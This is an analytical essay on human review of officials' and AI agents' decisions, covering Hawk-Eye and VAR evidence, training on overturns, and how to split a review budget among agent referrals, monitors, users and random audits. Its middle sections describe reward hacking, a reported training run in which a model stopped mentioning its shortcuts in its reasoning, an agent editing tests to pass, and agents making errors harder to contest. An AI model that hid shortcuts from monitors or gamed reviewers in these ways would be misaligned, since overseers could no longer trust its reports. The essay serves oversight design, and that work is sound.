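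Learning from overturned calls is also a weak explanation for why the zone was smaller for the whole season. By mid-June, the fielding side had won more corrections than batters had, and a correction in the fielding side's favor is evidence that the called zone is too small. If umpires had learned mainly from being corrected, they would more likely have enlarged the zone. The new definition of the zone and the prospect of challenges are better explanations.

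More lasting learning does seem possible. The evidence on QuesTec suggests that baseball umpires improved during the years when the league graded them with cameras and gave them feedback. In the Padua study, the difference in aces between courts with and without Hawk-Eye had disappeared by 2010, because aces had become more common on the courts without it. Umpires may have applied what they learned on the Hawk-Eye courts to the others, though the study did not test this.

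### Leaving errors for the reviewer

Tennis umpires do not seem to have become less careful once Hawk-Eye could correct them. Their overall error rate on close calls did not rise, and relaxing would have been risky because players let more than half of wrong calls stand. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Margolin, Reimer and Schaupp, which found that inexperienced football referees did use real-time feedback as a safety net. Experienced officials who dislike being overruled in public may have little wish to do so.

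An official who is unsure can sensibly rely on review by choosing the option that a reviewer can correct. For example, IFAB's VAR protocol lets an assistant referee delay the offside flag when an attacker is about to score. If the attacker was offside, the officials can cancel the goal, but they cannot restart an attack that a mistaken flag has stopped. Tennis umpires who called more close balls in were doing much the same, though perhaps not deliberately.

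Review has had less effect on home advantage. Abbate, Cross and Uhrig (2025) compared the top leagues of 16 countries between 2009 and 2019, using differences in when VAR arrived to estimate its effect. VAR had a negligible effect on home advantage, although offsides and yellow cards became less common. *Referee Bias in South American Football* (2021) found a large home bias in the continent's two main club cups, and its early tests found no change in that bias in matches with VAR. The result most favourable to VAR comes from Gasparetto and Loktionov (2023), who found that bias in cards and penalties across 2,279 Brazilian league matches was smaller after VAR but still present. Their later seasons include the pandemic, when many matches had no crowd, which could also have reduced bias.

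Home advantage also has causes that referees don't control, such as travel, so a stable home advantage does not prove that referees stayed equally biased. But VAR's narrow scope probably also helps explain why home advantage stayed stable. In these years VAR could not review ordinary fouls or most yellow cards, so it could not correct a referee who favoured the home side in those decisions. Similarly, an operator who reviews only an agent's payments should not expect its emails to improve.

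### How review reaches an AI agent

AI agents face no obvious counterpart to the pressure of a crowd and a large screen. Review can change an agent's behaviour through training, which alters the model, or through the text the agent reads while working. If the reversal of a decision is not included in either, it will not affect the agent's next decision.

If a reviewer stops a coding agent from deleting a directory and the rejection appears in the agent's working text, the agent may avoid similar deletions for the rest of the session. A new session starts without that text, so the agent may try the same thing again unless the operator has saved a note or used the case in training. Umpires' adjustments also faded by the next game, but a written note can carry an agent's correction into later sessions. The operator should specify in the note which deletions it covers, because an agent could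 read "do not delete this directory" as applying to one folder or to every deletion.

The operator can also require an agent to run tests or check file ownership before it acts, rather than rely on the prospect of review to make it more careful. But training can undo that care if it rewards the agent for the result after its mistakes have been corrected.

For example, suppose an agent makes an error in 20% of tasks, or 5% if it first checks its work. An error deducts 1 from its training score, and the time spent checking deducts 0.1. Without a reviewer, checking reduces the average deduction for errors by 0.15, so training favours it. If a reviewer fixes 60% of errors and errors are counted only after review, checking reduces that deduction by just 0.15 × 0.4, or 0.06, so training favours skipping it. The agent's error rate then returns to 20%, and 8% of tasks still contain an error after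 review, compared with 5% when the agent had no reviewer and checked its own work.

This agent is like an umpire with c = 0 in Almog and colleagues' model, who values a corrected error as much as a correct call. Operators can avoid the problem by scoring the agent's original action, before any correction.

### Training on what people challenge

An agent trained on overturns learns only from the actions that are reviewed. Suppose an agent approves or refuses refund claims for a shop that considers wrong approvals and wrong refusals equally bad. Each overturn deducts 1 from the agent's training score. Customers contest 40% of wrong refusals, but only 2% of wrong approvals come to light, because the customers who receive the money have no reason to complain.

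Let p be the chance that a claim is invalid. Refusing it has an expected penalty of 0.40 × (1 − p), and approving it has an expected penalty of 0.02 × p. The agent scores better by refusing only when

p > 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 95%.

The agent should refuse a claim whenever p, the probability that the claim is invalid, is above 50%. But training would teach it to approve claims that are 90% likely to be invalid, and the number of overturns would fall as it learned to do so.

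| Source of training penalties | Average penalty for a wrong refusal | Average penalty for a wrong approval | Agent refuses when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' complaints and chance discoveries | 0.40 | 0.02 | 95% |
| The same, plus random audits of 10% of decisions | 0.46 | 0.118 | 80% |
| Random audits alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 50% |

Random audits reduce the distortion from complaints but don't remove it. To correct for the rest, the operator can train on the audits alone, or divide each penalty by the chance that someone would have reviewed that error. In the middle row, dividing would multiply the penalty for an overturned approval by about 8.5 and for an overturned refusal by about 2.2, which restores the 50% threshold. Without the audits, the penalty for an overturned approval would have to be multiplied by 50, and a few cases could dominate the training.

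These corrections work only if the operator knows how likely review was, but the agent can influence that likelihood. Suppose it learns to write refusals so long or discouraging that customers contest only 10% of the wrong ones. Its penalty for wrong refusals falls by three-quarters, even though its decisions are no better. Tennis umpires had no comparable way to make a wrong call harder to notice. Random audits are less vulnerable to this problem because auditors select decisions whether or not customers contest them.

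### When training penalises what the reviewer can see

Google has reported a case in which a training signal changed what a model disclosed. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. The run did not contribute to any production model.

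Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of the finished work that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number grew by the same 26%. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end, so the number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46. Yet a reviewer who relied on the model's reasoning would have seen a small improvement, or a large one if they only counted suspicious words.

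In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the other run. It does not show that the penalty caused the increase in shortcuts, which might have happened anyway as training continued. The model also need not have intended to hide anything, because training can make penalised words less common without any such intent.

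Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An operator can still read the reasoning to decide which actions to review, and base any penalty on the action itself. For instance, if a coding agent edits a test to make it pass, the file history shows the edit whether or not the agent mentioned it. The operator should also keep the results of some random audits out of training. If overturns become rarer in the reviews used for training but not in those audits, the agent has probably learned what reviewers notice.

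## Dividing one review budget among the triggers

Users, agents, monitors and random draws each trigger reviews that catch some errors the others miss. The same people do all these reviews, so the operator has to decide how many each trigger gets.

### Fifty reviews for 1,000 actions

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent takes 1,000 actions a day, and 20 of them are wrong. People can review 50 actions a day and recognise every error they see. The operator gives 30 reviews to actions the agent refers, 12 to actions a monitor picks and 8 to actions drawn at random from the rest. Each review covers a different action.

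Thirty percent of the actions the agent refers are wrong, so reviewing them catches 9 errors. Reviewing the monitor's picks, 15% of which are wrong, catches another 1.8. That leaves 9.2 errors among the other 958 actions, a rate of just under 1%, so the eight random reviews catch an average of 0.08. In total, people catch about 10.9 of the 20 errors.

The random reviews look wasteful. If each of the monitor's next eight picks had a 10% chance of containing an error, reviewing them instead would catch about 0.7 more errors a day, or 22 a month.

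In exchange for those 22 errors, the operator gets 240 random audits a month, which can be used to estimate how many errors the other triggers miss. If one month's audits find two errors, the best estimate is that eight errors a day go unnoticed, with a 95% interval from 1 to 29. One month of audits can therefore rule out 50 missed errors a day but can't distinguish 5 from 20. If three months of audits find seven errors, the interval narrows to between 4 and 19.

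### Where the next review should go

The general rule is to reserve enough random audits to check the other triggers, then spend each remaining review where it will prevent the most expected harm. What counts is the value of a trigger's *next* review, which can be far below its average. Suppose the agent ranks its referrals by how doubtful it is:

| Reviews | Share wrong | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
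| The agent's ten most doubtful referrals | 50% | 5.0 |
| Its next ten | 28% | 2.8 |
| Its last ten | 12% | 1.2 |
| The monitor's 12 picks | 15% | 1.8 |
| The monitor's next eight picks, not reviewed at present | 10% | 0.8 |

The present division of reviews is about right if all errors are equally harmful. On average, 30% of the agent's referrals are wrong, compared with 15% of the monitor's picks. But the agent's last ten referrals are wrong only 12% of the time, and further ones would probably be worse, so the agent's higher average doesn't justify giving it more of the monitor's reviews. If the monitor mostly picks payments, and a wrong payment does five times as much harm as the agent's other errors, the monitor's next eight picks should replace eight of the agent's last ten referrals.

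The operator can't know the 10% figure without reviewing some of those picks. Four reviews a day for a month would give 120 results, enough to estimate the rate to within about five percentage points.

Researchers study a similar choice under the name *learning to defer*, which means training a system to decide which cases to hand to a person. Much of the early work set no limit on anyone's workload, so if one expert was best at everything, the system would send that expert every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) added a limit for each person. Its system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely a model and each analyst are to judge a fraud alert correctly. It then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, aiming to minimize the cost of errors within everyone's limit.

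The case a model is least sure about is not always the best one to hand over. Suppose an analyst has time to review only one of two alerts. On alert A, the model has a 50% chance of being right and the analyst 60%. On alert B, the model has a 70% chance and the analyst 95%. The model is less sure about A, but reviewing B raises the chance of a correct decision by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for A.

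In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF reduced the cost of wrong decisions by an average of 8.4%. The analysts handled about nine-tenths of the alerts, so the results are better evidence about who should review a case than about which 5% of cases to review.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) comes closer to the operator's problem, with review budgets as small as 5% of cases. Its proposed score predicts what the reviewer will say, whether that would change the action, and how much the change would be worth. By that logic, a review has no value if the agent would act the same way whatever the reviewer said.

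### If the agent is overconfident

An agent's confidence can be a poor guide to its errors. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had small language models answer each question 20 times and treated agreement among the answers as confidence. On medical questions, even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and another only 68%.

Suppose the agent in the example still makes 20 errors a day and refers 30 actions, but is now often confident when it is wrong, so only 10% of the actions it refers are errors. The monitor's hit rate stays at 15%.

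| Per day, unless stated | Well-judged referrals | Overconfident agent |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught through self-referral | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Errors left for the other triggers | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Errors caught through the monitor | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Errors caught at random | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Errors missed | 9.1 | 15.1 |
| Errors expected in a month's 240 audits | 2.3 | 3.8 |

The monitor might catch about one more error a day because more errors remain, but only if it detects the extra ones as easily as the others.

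The operator would soon notice that reviewers were overturning 10% of referrals instead of 30%. The agent could have become overconfident, or it could have improved and stopped making six of its errors. Audits can distinguish the two, because the error rate among unreviewed actions rises to 1.6% if the agent has become overconfident and stays just under 1% if it has improved. But reliably detecting a difference that small takes about 1,800 audits, or seven and a half months at eight a day.

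The audits work much faster if the agent records how sure it is of every action. Suppose the overconfident agent puts the average chance of error in its unreviewed actions at 0.1%. If that were true, 240 audits would find two or more errors only about 2% of the time. At the real rate of 1.6%, they would do so about 89% of the time, so one month of audits is usually enough to show that the agent's confidence is wrong.

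Moving reviews from the agent to the monitor would recover little of the loss. If the agent's last ten referrals are now wrong 4% of the time, giving eight of those reviews to the monitor would catch about 0.5 more errors a day, while the agent's overconfidence lets through six more errors a day. The operator would do better to retrain the agent or restrict what it may do.

### How many reviews to reserve for audits

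The same figures give a rough test of whether eight audits a day are worthwhile. The audits result in about 22 fewer corrections a month, but they prevent about 180 errors if they lead the operator to fix an overconfident agent one month sooner. On these numbers, the audits are worthwhile if the chance of such a problem appearing in any month is above about one in eight. The threshold is lower if the problem would otherwise last more than one extra month.

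Without audits, a system that chooses its own reviews can cut off the evidence it needs to correct its errors. Saketos and colleagues' system gets feedback on an answer only if it sends the question to an expert. If a model's first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may overestimate accuracy at that level and stop sending those questions, so it never gets the evidence to correct its estimate. Their remedy is to assume that the model's accuracy is at the low end of what the evidence allows until more reviews come in. A version of this method had the lowest excess cost in all six of their main simulations, but it assumes that accuracy at each level never changes. Once the system stops sending questions at a level, a model update could make those answers worse without anyone noticing, whereas random audits would keep sampling them.

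Tax authorities offer the closest real case. The US Internal Revenue Service examines roughly 15,000 randomly drawn returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and separately audits returns that look suspicious. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) used results from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could do both jobs. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised a lot of revenue but gave badly biased estimates of total unpaid tax. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias.

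Henderson and colleagues also tried giving riskier returns a higher chance of selection and weighting the results to correct for it. This kept the estimate unbiased and raised about as much revenue, but the estimate varied more from sample to sample.

Audits can reduce total human work. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) simulates a fraud team that may approve payments automatically only after random audits have shown that few payments with similar scores are fraudulent. Analysts review all other payments, and audits of automatically approved payments count towards the same workload.

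| Payments audited at random | Payments that people reviewed, audits included |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

Too few audits left the team without the evidence to automate, so analysts kept reviewing payments that were probably fine, while too many became the main burden. The best rate differed in Deng's other data, where it was 20% for both card payments and blockchain transactions when audit results arrived without delay. An operator should therefore expect to find its own best rate by trial. These audits replayed past records with known outcomes, so the results don't account for analysts' mistakes.

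*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a mixed budget for checking whether staff understand research that AI has done. Auditors use their judgment and risk measures to choose much of the work they examine, and draw a portion at random to track trends. If a quarter of the audited work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But at the 1% error rate among unreviewed actions in the example, 17 audits would have only about a 15% chance of finding an error.

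### Adding users and irreversible actions

Now suppose ten people use the agent, and each can request reviews every day until one request fails. On a typical day they ask about six actions that no other trigger has selected, and two of the six are wrong. These requests find one error for every three reviews, a higher rate than the agent's last ten referrals, so they should replace six of those referrals. People would then catch about 12.1 errors a day instead of 10.9.

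Because of the refund, requests have no fixed limit. On a day when the agent goes badly wrong, users might make 20 good requests. These should displace the agent's weakest referrals first and then the monitor's weakest picks, but not the random audits, since a bad day is when the operator most needs to know how much it is missing. If few requests have come in by late afternoon, the monitor can use the spare reviews.

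Requests also arrive unevenly, so the cut-off for review should change with the queue. In Saketos and colleagues' main simulations, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. If experts answered at once, the system should send them any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But an expert finishes a review in only 35% of rounds, and the possible wait lowers the cut-off to at most 69%, even when the queue is empty. The cut-off falls further as the queue grows, so only more doubtful answers should be sent. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies the same kind of congestion among people who review online posts.

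Mandatory reviews of irreversible actions stay outside this budget. If the agent takes five such actions a day, the operator sets aside time for at least five reviews on top of the 50. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes mandatory review for a purchasing agent. Routine reorders go ahead, but a multi-year exclusive contract goes to the procurement director with the supplier evidence and the reason for the escalation. The design can also lower the agent's spending limit if its recent record looks worrying. Audit results could be used for this.

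A fixed rule should identify these actions, because a learned risk score can be wrong about an action that matters. *NEXUS* (2026) uses fixed rules that block critical violations regardless of its learned score. But in one test, NEXUS allowed six actions it should have blocked, and its rules had produced little or no warning about any of them.

### Which parts have been tested together

Researchers have tested several pairs of these parts, mostly with simulated reviewers or old records.

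| Source | What it combines | Who reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | Model scores and a limit for each reviewer | Simulated analysts |
| Saketos and colleagues | A model's confidence and a queue | Simulated experts who are always right |
| Turan | A monitor's risk scores and a reviewer who tires | A simulated reviewer |
| Henderson and colleagues | Risk scores and random audits | Tax auditors, from past records |
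| Deng | Fraud scores and random audits in one workload | Nobody; known outcomes |
| *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* | An agent's requests and its disagreements with another model | Nobody; known outcomes |
| IT Brief UK, on OpenAI | A monitor and employees' reports | OpenAI's safety and security staff |

Two further papers extend the work on reviewers' limits. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models how a reviewer's accuracy changes with the amount of work already done, and keeps the workload between a minimum and a maximum. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns who is good at which task as the work arrives, whereas most earlier methods learned from a fixed set of past cases.

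The test that included an agent's own requests was very small. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent judged 60 cases and got 39 right. Its developers then tried a rule that sent a case to a person if the agent asked for help or contradicted a classifier's fairly confident answer. The rule selected two cases, and the agent was wrong in both, which is a 100% overturn rate, but the rule missed the agent's other 19 errors. The developers had also chosen the rule after seeing where the agent failed.

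OpenAI has used two triggers together, a monitor and employee reports, on a much larger scale. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and sent about 1,000 to staff, many of them deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately, as well as some they hadn't. These figures don't show how many problems both the monitor and employees missed.

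None of these studies combines agents' referrals, a monitor, users with a refundable quota, random audits and mandatory reviews in one plan. The example's arithmetic assumes that the triggers don't affect one another, which may be wrong. Users who know about the monitor may stop checking the agent's work, and an agent may refer less if it learns in training that the monitor will catch its errors. An operator could test the effect on users by telling a randomly chosen half of them about the monitor and comparing how many real errors each half reports.

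### What a pilot should record

The operator should count each trigger's requests every day, including those that reviewers had no time for. A plan should also give the expected number of cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a percentage alone does not define a policy. "Review 5%" means 50 reviews a day at 1,000 daily actions and 500 at 10,000.

The limit of 50 should come from records. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) recommends plotting reviewers' errors against their daily workload for each type of task, then keeping the workload below the point where errors start to rise. If requests exceed that limit, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that the system slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

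The operator needs the overturn rate for each trigger. It also needs a separate rate for each trigger's least certain requests, because another trigger's requests might replace them.

**Audited misses.** A pilot can include more audits than normal operation. With extra reviewers, it could run 30 audits a day for a month, or 900 in total. If the reviewers found nine errors in those 900, they would estimate about ten missed errors a day, with a 95% interval from 4 to 18.

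If reviewers recognise only 60% of the errors they see, they catch 6.5 errors a day in the original example instead of 10.9, and the audits understate how many errors remain. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, suggest planting known flaws and counting how many get past both the monitor and the human reviewers. Reviewers who suspect they are being tested will probably do better than usual. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at leading AI companies. They report that people at Anthropic read about 50 of the roughly 100,000 sessions that monitors flag each week, after software has filtered and summarised them.

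Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay in correcting an agent's action into the time from the action to the flag, from the flag to the start of review, and from the start of review to the correction. In one incident at OpenAI, the monitor raised a flag within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. An operator that measured only the time to first review would have missed most of that delay.

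Late results also make audits less useful. In Deng's blockchain data, with 20% of transactions audited, a seven-period delay in getting the results reduced the share of decisions the system could automate from 75% to 42%.

**Harm prevented per review.** For each trigger, the operator should estimate the harm avoided by timely corrections and divide it by the number of reviews. Suppose catching an error saves an hour of repair work and a review takes five minutes. In the original division, reviewing a self-referral saves an average of 18 minutes of repair work, reviewing a case the monitor picked saves 9, and a random audit saves about 0.6. Reviewing the agent's last ten referrals saves about seven minutes each, which is more than the five minutes a review takes, so they are worth reviewing. If a review took eight minutes, they would not be, even if reviewers had nothing else to do.
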